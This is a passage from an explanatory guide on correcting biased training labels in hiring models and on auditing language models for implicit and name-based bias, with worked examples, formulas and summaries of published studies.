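With *η* at 20%, *v* must be below 0.375 / *r*. For groups of equal size, the limit is 0.75, twice the limit for an unconstrained model. If Group B makes up less than 37.5% of the data, the constraint works however many qualified people the recruiters overlooked, as long as they recognised some. These results assume unlimited data.

Equalised odds is a stricter requirement, under which false positive rates must match as well as true positive rates. Here it would rule out a perfect model, which would accept all 500 qualified people in each group. Measured against the recorded labels, that model has no false positives among Group A's 500 negatives, but 100 among Group B's 600, or 17%.

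Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their worked example is about people missing from the data. Suppose Group B has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified, and half of the qualified ones never reach the dataset. A perfect model would accept 250 of the remaining 750, or 33%, compared with 50% of Group A, which violates demographic parity. Their conclusion is too strong when the overlooked people are still in the data but wrongly labelled as unqualified. If the two groups are equally qualified and mislabelling is the only problem, a perfect model accepts half of each group and satisfies demographic parity.

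Equal opportunity also has a weakness when recruiters make mistakes in both directions. Suppose they mislabel 30% of Group B's qualified applicants and 30% of its unqualified ones. They then record 500 people as qualified, including 150 who are not. A perfect model rejects those 150, so its measured true positive rate is 70% in Group B and 100% in Group A. Training can close this apparent gap only by making the model worse.

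In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) flipped 30% of the women's labels in the Adult census data, in both directions, and left the men's labels unchanged. Requiring equal true positive rates then lowered accuracy from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%. Before using this constraint, a company therefore needs to know whether its recruiters mainly overlooked good candidates in Group B or judged the whole group carelessly.

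### Weighting the examples

Another approach keeps the ordinary training procedure but gives some examples more weight. The best-known version is reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed. Each person's example is weighted by the number of people who would have the same group and label if group and label were unrelated, divided by the number who actually do.

In the company's records, 45% of all labels are positive, so if group and label were unrelated, each group of 1,000 would have 450 positives and 550 negatives.

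| | Recorded | Expected | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 500 | 450 | 0.9 | 450 |
| Group A, negative | 500 | 550 | 1.1 | 550 |
| Group B, positive | 400 | 450 | 1.125 | 450 |
| Group B, negative | 600 | 550 | 0.917 | 550 |

Both groups are now 45% positive. But if the recruiters judged Group A correctly, the right figure is 50%, and these weights make the model slightly too strict with everyone. Blum and Stangl leave Group A alone and multiply only the weight of Group B's positives. If *p* is the share of positives in Group A, the factor is:

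[1 − *p*(1 − *v*)] / [(1 − *v*)(1 − *p*)]

With *p* at 0.5 and *v* at 0.2, the factor is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Group B's 400 positives then count as 600, equal to its 600 negatives, which brings the group to 50% positive. The method also works past the tipping point. When *v* is 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 40 positives above Group B's cut-off count as 120 against 60 negatives, and the model accepts these applicants again.

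Weighting can fail if the dataset is also missing people. Suppose a quarter of each group is truly qualified, and Group B has 100 qualified and 300 unqualified applicants. The recruiters overlook 50 of the qualified ones, and 200 of the unqualified ones never enter the data. The records then contain 50 positives among 200 people, which is still a quarter, so the factor is 1 and the weights change nothing. But half of the group's qualified applicants have the wrong label, so a model is equally accurate on the recorded labels whether it accepts or rejects the qualified applicants. The equal opportunity constraint can still recover the right classifier here.

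### Bias as a shift in the odds

The recruiters in Blum and Stangl's model overlook an outstanding applicant as often as a borderline one. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, instead assume that recruiters try to be accurate but may be unaware of their bias. The recruiters' labels are then as close to the true ones as a given overall amount of bias allows.

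Let *t* be the probability that an unbiased judge would give an applicant a positive label, and *q* the probability that the recruiters do. Jiang and Nachum measure the distance between the two by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*q* log(*q* / *t*) + (1 − *q*) log[(1 − *q*) / (1 − *t*)]

In the simplest case, the bias lowers Group B's average *q* by a fixed amount and leaves Group A alone. To find the labels that minimise the average distance, one adds a multiplier *λ* times *q* for each member of Group B and sets the derivative to zero. This gives:

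log[*q* / (1 − *q*)] = log[*t* / (1 − *t*)] − *λ*

The bias divides the odds of a positive label by *e*^*λ* for everyone in Group B. To reverse it, training should count the group's positives *e*^*λ* times as heavily as its negatives. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the recorded labels with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels with a slightly different mix of applicants. They chose this measure of distance partly because it leads to a simple formula, so the formula is not evidence that recruiters behave this way.

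On the résumé data, the ratio that brings Group B to 50% is again 1.5, so the two accounts of the bias lead to the same weights. They differ in which applicants the recruiters underrated:

| True chance of being qualified | Chance of a positive label if recruiters overlook a fifth at random | Chance if bias divides the odds by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 56% | 61% |
| 90% | 72% | 86% |

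If the bias shifts the odds, a weight of 1.5 restores every true chance exactly. If the recruiters overlooked people at random, the weight restores the 50% cut-off but raises the strongest applicants' estimated chance from 72% to only 79%, when it should be 90%. A company that only accepts or rejects applicants at the cut-off would be unaffected, but one that interviews the ten highest-scoring people would still pass over the best of Group B. The relabelled sample can help the company judge which account is closer to the truth, because it can be used to check whether the overlooked applicants were mostly borderline.

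The company does not need to know *λ* in advance, because the training procedure searches for it:

1. Start with *λ* at zero, so that all examples have equal weight, and train a model.
2. Measure how far the model's decisions are from the chosen fairness requirement.
3. If the model accepts too few people from Group B, raise *λ* in proportion to the shortfall.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain the model and repeat.

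Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five standard datasets with four fairness requirements each. It produced the smallest violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons, each of which included an unconstrained model and up to two other methods. The table shows the results for demographic parity, where a violation of zero means the model meets the requirement.

| Dataset | Violation, unweighted | Violation, weighted | Error, unweighted | Error, weighted |
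|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.035 | 0.006 | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| Reoffending (Compas) | 0.205 | 0.016 | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Crime in communities | 0.421 | 0.011 | 11.6% | 30.1% |
| German credit | 0.077 | 0.014 | 24.9% | 25.2% |
| Income (Adult) | 0.117 | 0.004 | 14.2% | 16.5% |

The error rates compare the model with recorded labels, so they cannot show whether it moved closer to the truth.

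In another experiment, where the true labels were known, Jiang and Nachum changed a random fifth of the training labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to "2". An ordinary model trained on these labels classified 88.2% of the test digits correctly. The weighted model classified 96.2% correctly, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on correct labels. However, the researchers had given the method the correct share of 2s, one tenth, while the résumé company does not know for certain what share of Group B is qualified.

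### Correcting for known error rates

If a company can estimate how often its recruiters make each kind of mistake, it does not have to assume anything about how many people in each group are qualified. Wang and colleagues adapt an existing correction for noisy labels to error rates that differ between groups. Let *ε*⁺ be the share of a group's qualified people whom recruiters recorded as unqualified, and *ε*⁻ the share of its unqualified people whom they recorded as qualified. During training, software calculates a loss, or penalty, for each decision. The corrected loss for someone with a positive label is:

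[(1 − *ε*⁻) × loss if truly qualified − *ε*⁺ × loss if truly unqualified] / (1 − *ε*⁺ − *ε*⁻)

For a negative label, the two kinds of person and the two error rates change places. In Group B, *ε*⁺ is 0.2 and *ε*⁻ is zero. If a wrong decision normally costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, the corrected costs are:

| Recorded label in Group B | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|
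| Qualified | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Unqualified | 1 | 0 |

Of Group B's 500 qualified applicants, 400 are labeled positive and 100 negative. Accepting them all gives a total loss of 400 × (−0.25) + 100 × 1 = 0, and rejecting them all gives 400 × 1.25 = 500. Correct labels would have given the same losses. The calculation works on average even if nobody knows which 100 labels are wrong.

Wang and colleagues also propose group-weighted peer loss, a version that needs only the sum of the two error rates in each group. It subtracts a penalty based on the model's prediction for one random person and the label of another, which discourages the model from always predicting the most common label.

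They flipped between 10% and 55% of the labels in each category of the training data, left the test labels unchanged, and tested both versions in six comparisons. When error rates were estimated by confident learning, the first version reduced the largest gap between groups' true or false positive rates in four comparisons and increased it in two. The peer version reduced it in all six. On the Adult dataset, the gap fell from 8.4 percentage points to 1.4 with the first version and 1.7 with the second. Accuracy remained at about 75% or 76%, compared with 84% for a model trained on the original labels, so neither version recovered most of the lost accuracy.

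Teams should be cautious about how Wang and colleagues correct the fairness constraint. Their correction estimates the real true positive rate as (1 − *ε*⁺) times the measured true positive rate plus *ε*⁺ times the measured false positive rate. In Group B, a perfect model has a measured true positive rate of 100% and a measured false positive rate of 17%, so the formula gives 83% when the real true positive rate is 100%. The proof assumes that the model's decision is related to the true label only through the recorded label, but the model also uses the application. The corrected loss does not depend on this formula.

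The corrected loss depends on recruiters making mistakes at the same rate throughout a group. If they overlooked only the graduates of one women's college, an average error rate of 20% would be too low for those graduates and too high for everyone else in Group B.

### Changing the labels

Some methods change suspicious labels before training. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) gives every example a score that combines how uncertain a model's prediction for it is, how much its label differs from those of similar people, and whether changing the label would bring the groups' positive rates closer together. It then changes the highest-scoring labels until, by its calculation, each group's positive rate should be within 5% of the overall rate.

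On the résumé data, the overall rate is 45%, so the permitted range is 42.75% to 47.25%. The method would change 28 negative labels to positive and 28 positive labels to negative. Even if all the negative labels it changed were wrong, it would correct only 28 of the 100 mistakes in Group B. The 28 changes from positive to negative would all be new mistakes, because everyone the recruiters recorded as qualified was qualified.

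Sulaiman and Roy tested the method on detecting fraud in a million bank account applications. They added errors to the labels of applicants aged 50 and over. With 5% of those labels wrong, the model scored 0.874 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.813 for an earlier method of changing labels. With 20% wrong, the scores were 0.799 and 0.752. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the earlier method's score is an average over 50 randomly chosen settings. The researchers had also shuffled the applicants' age groups before adding the errors, which made fraud equally common in both groups.

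*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a method in which a team states how it thinks bias entered the labels and trains the model on that assumption. One test used celebrity photographs whose labels, such as whether a person's mouth was slightly open, were already inconsistent. Training on cleaned labels improved the model's F1 score by about 10%, and the method achieved part of that improvement without cleaned labels.

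Jiang and Nachum argue that weighting is legally safer than changing labels, because a court might regard changed labels as falsified data. Weighting also leaves the original records intact, so a mistaken correction is easier to undo.

### Choosing from a biased ranking

When a ranking comes from a committee or a supplier's model, a company cannot change it by retraining, but it can still set rules for choosing from it. One example is the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002. It required teams to interview at least one minority candidate when hiring a head coach. Companies including Amazon and Microsoft later adopted versions of it.

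Critics of the rule worry that it replaces strong candidates with weaker ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when this happens. In their model, an applicant's potential is the value of their future work, and a committee shortlists the people it ranks highest. The committee sees Group A applicants' potential correctly but divides Group B applicants' potential by a factor *β*. Both groups' potentials come from the same power law, in which a few people are far better than the rest. With the law's parameter set to 1, the chance that a person exceeds a given level falls to a quarter when that level doubles.

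Suppose there are two places and the committee would give both to Group A. The rule makes it replace the weaker of the two with the best applicant from Group B. Whether this helps depends on the ratio between the average potential of the new person and that of the person replaced. For large groups of equal size, the ratio is:

2(1 + *c*)^1.5 × [1 − √(*c* / (1 + *c*)) × (1 + 1 / (2(1 + *c*)))], where *c* = 1 / *β*²

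| Factor (*β*) | Average potential of the new person relative to the one replaced | Chance that the new person is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 48% |
| 1.85 | 1.00 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 61% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 75% |

With a bias factor of 1.5, reserving a place for Group B lowers the average potential of the person in that place by about 12%. With a factor of 2, it raises that average by about 5%. If a mildly biased committee still prefers two people from Group A, the best person in Group B was probably no stronger than they were. A heavily biased committee would have preferred Group A anyway, so its choice is weak evidence of who is better.

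Whether the rule raises quality also depends on the relative size of the groups. When the bias is unlimited and the parameter is 1, the rule raises quality only if Group B has more than a quarter as many applicants as Group A. The shape of the distribution matters even more. If potential has an upper limit, as an exam mark does, and the groups are the same size, reserving one of two places for Group B raises average quality for any bias in the model, provided there are enough applicants. A company with one star salesperson could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the rule from a company whose employees all perform within a narrow range.

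These results cover one decision. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) models a panel that hires repeatedly and learns from the results. The panel becomes less biased when the people it chooses perform better than it expected. Without the rule, a panel with many applicants rarely chooses anyone from Group B, so it has little chance to discover its mistake, and its bias falls more slowly the more applicants there are. With the rule, the number of applicants does not affect how quickly the bias falls. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions that the panel sees the true value of the people it chooses and never receives evidence that would increase its bias.

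Celis and colleagues also ran an experiment with 76 people. In each of 25 rounds, participants chose ten of 100 coloured tiles and tried to maximise their total value. Half the tiles were blue, and their displayed values were on average two thirds of their real values. After each round, participants saw the real values of the tiles they had chosen. About half the participants had to choose at least one blue tile.

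In the last 15 rounds, participants under the rule chose 4.0 blue tiles on average and the others chose 2.5, when about five would have been ideal. The difference is more than the one tile that the rule required. The rule therefore led people to choose more from the underrated group, but their choices were worth slightly less overall, at 87% of the best achievable total compared with 89% for the others. The task was easier than hiring, because the bias was in the displayed numbers rather than in participants' own judgement, and because employers seldom learn exactly what an employee was worth.

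### If the groups are not equally qualified

Except for Wang and colleagues' corrected loss, most of these methods rely on an assumption about the truth, usually that the groups are equally qualified. Reweighing gives every group the same share of positives. When Jiang and Nachum weight examples for demographic parity, they assume that the true labels satisfy it. Kleinberg and Raghavan draw both groups' potentials from the same distribution.

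Equal opportunity also depends on this premise, at least in Blum and Stangl's proof. Suppose half of Group A but only 30% of Group B are above the cut-off, and *η* is still 20%. The best classifier identifies 80% of the qualified people in Group A and 63% of those in Group B, because a larger share of Group B's qualified people are below the cut-off. Equal opportunity requires these two rates to match, so it would exclude this classifier even if every label were correct.

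Weighting can do harm in the same way. Suppose the recruiters made no mistakes and Group B really had 400 qualified applicants. A weight of 1.5 would make a 40% chance of being qualified look like 50%, so the model would accept people from Group B at 40% while requiring 50% from Group A. If instead 600 people in Group B were qualified and the recruiters had overlooked 200 of them, the same weight would correct only part of the bias.

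On the crime data, Jiang and Nachum's weights raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points. If the records are accurate, the model misclassifies about 18 more communities in every hundred, but some of those apparent errors are corrections if the records are biased. On the Adult dataset, weights that equalise the groups' rates treat real differences in income as errors in the labels.

Wang and colleagues tested their corrections on the Adult dataset without adding any label errors. Accuracy fell from 84% to 77% with the first version and 81% with the peer version, and the gap between groups grew from 0.5 percentage points to more than 3. Their method requires error rates, although it does not assume that the groups are equally qualified. Confident learning, which was used to estimate those rates, had apparently found errors that were not there.

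A history of biased decisions cannot settle the matter either. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate *β* from past hiring. If the groups are the same size and the parameter is 1, Group B should receive 1 / (1 + *β*²) of the offers, so 10 offers out of 50 imply that *β* is 2. But a fair committee would produce the same record if Group B's potential really were half of Group A's, and in that case every replacement under the Rooney Rule would lower quality.

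Supporters of these methods have good replies. Blum and Stangl admit that the premise may not be realistic everywhere, but point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates even though the police arrest members of those groups at very different rates. Wang and colleagues give the example of drug offences in the United States, where people of all races use and sell drugs at similar rates, yet some states have sent Black men to prison on drug charges at 20 to 50 times the rate of White men. A model trained on such records without correction would be badly wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that in many settings the real differences between groups appear small compared with the effects of bias.

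Leaving the labels unchanged means assuming that the recruiters made no systematic mistakes. The company's relabelled sample is evidence against this, and the company can use it instead of assuming that the groups are equal. The sample suggested that the recruiters overlooked between 68 and 130 qualified people in Group B, and therefore that between 468 and 530 of the group's 1,000 were qualified. To match those figures, the company would weight the group's positive labels by a factor between 1.32 and 1.69. It can train one model at each end of this range and have people review the applicants on whom the models disagree. If it wants equal acceptance rates whatever the sample shows, perhaps because past discrimination kept Group B out of training programmes, it can adopt them openly as a policy rather than present them as a correction of errors.

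### Limiting what the model can learn from

Ceccon and colleagues found that biased labels widen the gap between groups less when a model has weaker proxies. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses this finding to avoid estimating error rates or assuming that groups are equal. Isley and colleagues studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as correct, then added up to 2.5 points on average to the men's scores and subtracted the same from the women's.

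They first trained models on text embeddings, the long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. Although they had left out applicants' recorded gender, a model could infer it from the embeddings almost perfectly. To measure bias, they rewrote each application in a male and a female version and compared the predicted scores. In their theory, an added advantage of *b* points adds 2*b* × 0.91 to the gap between the two scores, where 0.91 measures how strongly the rewriting changes the model's estimate that the applicant is male. An advantage of one point therefore adds about 1.8 points to the gap.

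Isley and colleagues instead have experts write hundreds of specific criteria on topics such as coursework, grades, work experience and letters of recommendation. A language model scores each application on these criteria, and the final model takes these scores as input instead of the embeddings. They report that this reduced the disparities between groups and improved the quality of the students selected. They also criticise methods that force demographic parity on the embeddings, because such methods can penalise qualified applicants from some groups.

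This approach moves the assumptions into the list of criteria. If the experts include unpaid internships in the list, the model can still learn to reward them. The language model that scores the applications may have its own biases, which the company would need to test for separately.

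## Testing a model for implicit associations

A language model that scores job applications may associate men with engineering or White names with competence, and asking it directly reveals little. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a standard set of questions about who had behaved badly in stories that did not contain the answer. 98% of the time, it correctly replied that it did not have enough information. But when they asked it to write "black" or "white" after each of sixteen words, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

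Researchers look for implicit associations in a model's internal representations, in the words it pairs, in the length of its reasoning, and in its decisions about people who differ only in name, dialect or accent. A company about to use a model should rely mainly on tests of its decisions. The other tests can suggest where to look, but there is little evidence that they predict how a model will treat real applicants.

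### The word embedding association test

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the IAT, the timed sorting test for people, to word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that software assigns to a word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. "Doctor" and "nurse" get similar numbers because they occur in similar sentences. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) explains that the adapted test treats closeness between two words' embeddings as the counterpart of a fast human response.

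The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, the maximum, and unrelated words score near 0.

To test whether men's names are closer to careers and women's names to family, a researcher does the following:

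1. For each name, calculate its average similarity to a set of career words and subtract its average similarity to a set of family words.
2. Average these differences separately for the men's and the women's names, and subtract the women's average from the men's.
3. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the differences across all the names.

With four names and invented similarities, the first step might give:

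| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Paul | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Amy | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Lisa | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The men's average is 0.10 and the women's is −0.10. The standard deviation of the four differences is 0.112, so the effect size is 0.20 / 0.112, or 1.79, out of a maximum of 2.

A high score means the test separates the two sets of names cleanly, but the gap between them may still be tiny. If every difference in the table were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.79. Four names are also too few to rule out chance. There are six ways to split them into two pairs, so a random split would produce this result one time in six. With eight names on each side, there are 12,870 ways, so chance is easy to rule out.

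The 2017 study tested the embeddings for ten associations that psychologists had already studied in people, including flowers with pleasant words and men with science, and found all ten. This was early evidence that software can learn human associations from ordinary text.

The test works less well for current language models. It uses one fixed list of numbers for each word, but a modern model represents a word differently in each sentence. Researchers extended the test to whole sentences by placing the words in neutral templates. This version still requires access to a model's internal numbers, which many companies do not give outsiders. Even with access, researchers cannot tell from those numbers what the model will write.

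### Pairing words in a prompt

Bai and colleagues' word association test needs only the ability to send a model a message. The researcher gives the model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two names or group labels after each one, such as "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" and "office". The score is:

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about family) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

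A score of 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means every pairing goes against it. In one reply, GPT-4 divided fourteen school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the girls' seven subjects were arts or humanities, and five of the boys' seven were sciences or mathematics. The score for this reply is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports results from 33,600 prompts on 21 stereotypes. The eight models tested, which newer models have since replaced, included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several based on Meta's Llama. The researchers found biased associations for every stereotype except the two involving Asian and Hispanic names, although one of the 19 associations favoured gay people. The associations were strongest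 for race, followed by gender, health and religion. Larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones.

The average score was about 0.42 standard deviations above zero, a moderate effect. This figure is the reported test statistic of 76 divided by the square root of 33,600. The test statistic is so large mainly because there were so many prompts.

GPT-4 may do better on direct questions than on the word test partly because only the direct questions let it answer that it could not tell. A model that gives "white" only a slightly higher probability than "black" after "joyful" may still write "white" nearly every time, so a score of 1 does not mean the association is strong. The model might also respond as if the task were a word game in which the stereotype is the expected answer. Bai and colleagues do not think a score of zero is always desirable, since a model that had learned nothing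 about stereotypes could not recognise them in a text.

### Choosing between two people

Bai and colleagues also wrote a relative decision test, which asks the model to divide two roles between two people. In one example, the model first writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple who are running a wedding workshop and a management workshop. It then suggests who should lead each workshop. The researcher records 1 if the choice follows the stereotype and 0 if it goes the other way, then averages the scores over many prompts. An unbiased model would average 0.5.

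The models again showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 tended to suggest Ben for management and Julia for weddings, and to recommend people with Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic names for lower-status jobs than people with White names. The models refused to answer about a fifth of the prompts. If each remaining answer counts as 0 or 1, the reported test statistic implies that about 61% of the decisions went against the disadvantaged group.

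A direct comparison brings out more bias than separate judgements do, according to Bai and colleagues. To check this, they gave GPT-4 one person at a time and asked for a yes or no. Its rates of "yes" were:

| Proposed role | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 93% | 97% |
| Unfavourable | 59% | 85% |

They read these figures as an improvement on the comparison task. That is fair for the favourable roles, but GPT-4 was still much more likely to give unfavourable roles to the disadvantaged group. A company that tested only whether the model would recommend Group B's applicants for good jobs would miss this.

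### Whether associations predict decisions

The word test would be useful to the résumé company if it predicted decisions, because it is cheap and quick. Bai and colleagues found that the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high when GPT-4's association score was one point higher. For example, if the chance of such a decision is 50% at a score of 0, it is 73% at a score of 1.

This is weaker support than it seems, because Bai and colleagues put both tasks in the same prompt. They did this to match each association score with a decision, much as a psychologist would give one person both tests. But a model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" still has that answer in its context when it assigns the workshops, and it may just be staying consistent. The two tasks also covered the same stereotypes in similar words, which the researchers acknowledge may make the decision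 task less realistic.

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found biased associations in all of them. On average, the associations were strongest for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56). Stronger associations again predicted discriminatory choices, this time in medical decision tasks.

Associations and decisions can also be biased in opposite directions. Bai and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o had biases similar to those of the earlier models. In a large résumé test (described below in the section on names), the smaller GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured applicants with Black names. The contrast is only suggestive because these are different models, but it is a good reason not to infer hiring decisions from word associations. Psychologists face the same difficulty with the human IAT, which predicts behaviour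 weakly.

### Counting reasoning tokens

The human IAT measures how long people take to respond, whereas the word tests record only a model's answer. Lee and Lai looked for a closer equivalent of response time in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and more tokens require more computation. In *When AI Hesitates* (2026), Lai compares a model using more tokens to a person needing more time for a harder question.

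The test works like this:

1. Show the model lists of words that stand for two groups and two categories, such as men's and women's names, career words and family words.
2. Tell it to follow a rule. In the compatible condition the rule fits the stereotype (men with career, women with family), and in the incompatible condition it is reversed.
3. Give it one name, such as "Steve", and ask for the category.
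4. Count the reasoning tokens, and repeat with every name and 20 different wordings of the request.

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average token counts divided by their pooled standard deviation. OpenAI's o3-mini used an average of 69.8 tokens when men were paired with career and 98.6 when they were paired with family. The pooled standard deviation was about 49.9, so *d* is 28.8 / 49.9, or 0.58.

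Lee and Lai ran ten such tests on five models, sending 12,920 requests to each model. A positive figure means the model used more tokens when the rule went against the usual association.

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.04 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.26 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 0.34 |
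| White and Black names, pleasantness (version 1) | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| White and Black names, pleasantness (version 2) | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| White and Black names, pleasantness (version 3) | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Men and women, career and family | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.20 | −0.64 |
| Men and women, mathematics and arts | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.74 |
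| Men and women, science and arts | 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.56 |
| Mental and physical illness, permanence | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| Young and old people, pleasantness | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

For the first four models, 39 of the 40 figures are positive, though six of the 40 are too close to zero to be reliable. One of those six is Qwen's 0.07 for young and old people. Lee and Lai count it as significant in their text, but its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.22.

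Some of the largest effects involved flowers and weapons, which are not social groups. The test therefore seems to measure how much extra work a model does when an instruction goes against any familiar association. For race, the effect was moderate in o3-mini but close to zero in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b.

In all six tests of race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely reason. It also refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of those refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype. o3-mini refused 6%, but 85% of its refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, such as by pairing Black names with pleasant words and White names with unpleasant ones. Almost all refusals in the study concerned race. Lee and Lai left them out of the main results, and including them would have raised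 o3-mini's effects for race to about 0.8.

A team should report refusals alongside token counts. Extra tokens do not directly harm an applicant if the decision is the same. Lee and Lai did not test whether extra tokens make decisions worse, but they suggest this as a possibility for later research.

### Changing only the name

A name-swap test measures a decision directly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated the correspondence experiment that Kline and colleagues ran on large employers, with language models in place of the employers. They wrote pairs of applicant profiles for 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each of 14 models was given 24,024 pairs, one profile at a time, and answered yes or no on whether to offer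 the applicant a phone interview.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, output "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The results for gender were similar, and the largest gap was 5.8 points in favour of women, in Claude 3 Haiku. The table shows five of the models, with positive figures where a model favoured White names or men and negative figures where it favoured Black names or women.

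| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then began to remove it. Their data fit this account but cannot establish it, because they include only one model from the earlier period. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also found that language models favour female and Black candidates, and that they penalise disabled ones. A company that checks only for race and sex bias could miss the penalty for disability and conclude that its model is harmless.

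In an earlier study, from 2024, researchers at the University of Washington tested three open models on résumés. GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* reports that the models preferred the résumé with a White-sounding name in 85% of cases and the one with a woman's name in 11%. The 85% is not comparable with Gao and colleagues' gap of 2 points, because it counts how often the models preferred one group, and a tiny difference in score is enough to decide a preference.

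Comparing pass rates among real applicants is a poor substitute for swapping the names on applications. The adverse impact ratio divides one group's pass rate by the other's, and American auditors often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning. If a screener passes 35% of Group B and 50% of Group A, the ratio is 0.70, but the gap may come from a real difference in qualifications. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports that researchers found the ratio too imprecise to support strong conclusions and changed names and pronouns instead.

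### How many pairs a test needs

Only discordant pairs, in which the two versions of an application get different answers, contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was yes for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues checked such gaps with McNemar's test. If *b* and *c* are the two counts of discordant pairs, the test statistic is:

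(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here it is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Before starting, a team can estimate how many pairs it needs. If *d* is the expected share of discordant pairs and *g* is the smallest gap it wants to find, then the number that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × *d* / *g*²

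The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For GPT-3.5-turbo, *d* was 5.8%. The last column below shows how many applications a team would need from each group if it compared different people instead of pairs, assuming about half of the applications pass.

| Gap to detect | Pairs needed | Applications needed per group without pairing |
|---|---|---|
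| 1 point | 4,550 | 39,200 |
| 2 points | 1,140 | 9,800 |
| 3 points | 510 | 4,360 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs. Testing a model whose answers change more easily also takes more pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, 15% of the pairs were discordant, and at that rate detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 3,000 pairs.

If a test uses only 100 pairs and 5.8% of them are discordant, the margin of error is nearly 5 points. A result of "no significant bias" from such a test means very little, so a team should report the margin with the result. The test could miss a 2-point gap, which would affect 200 of every 10,000 applicants in the group.

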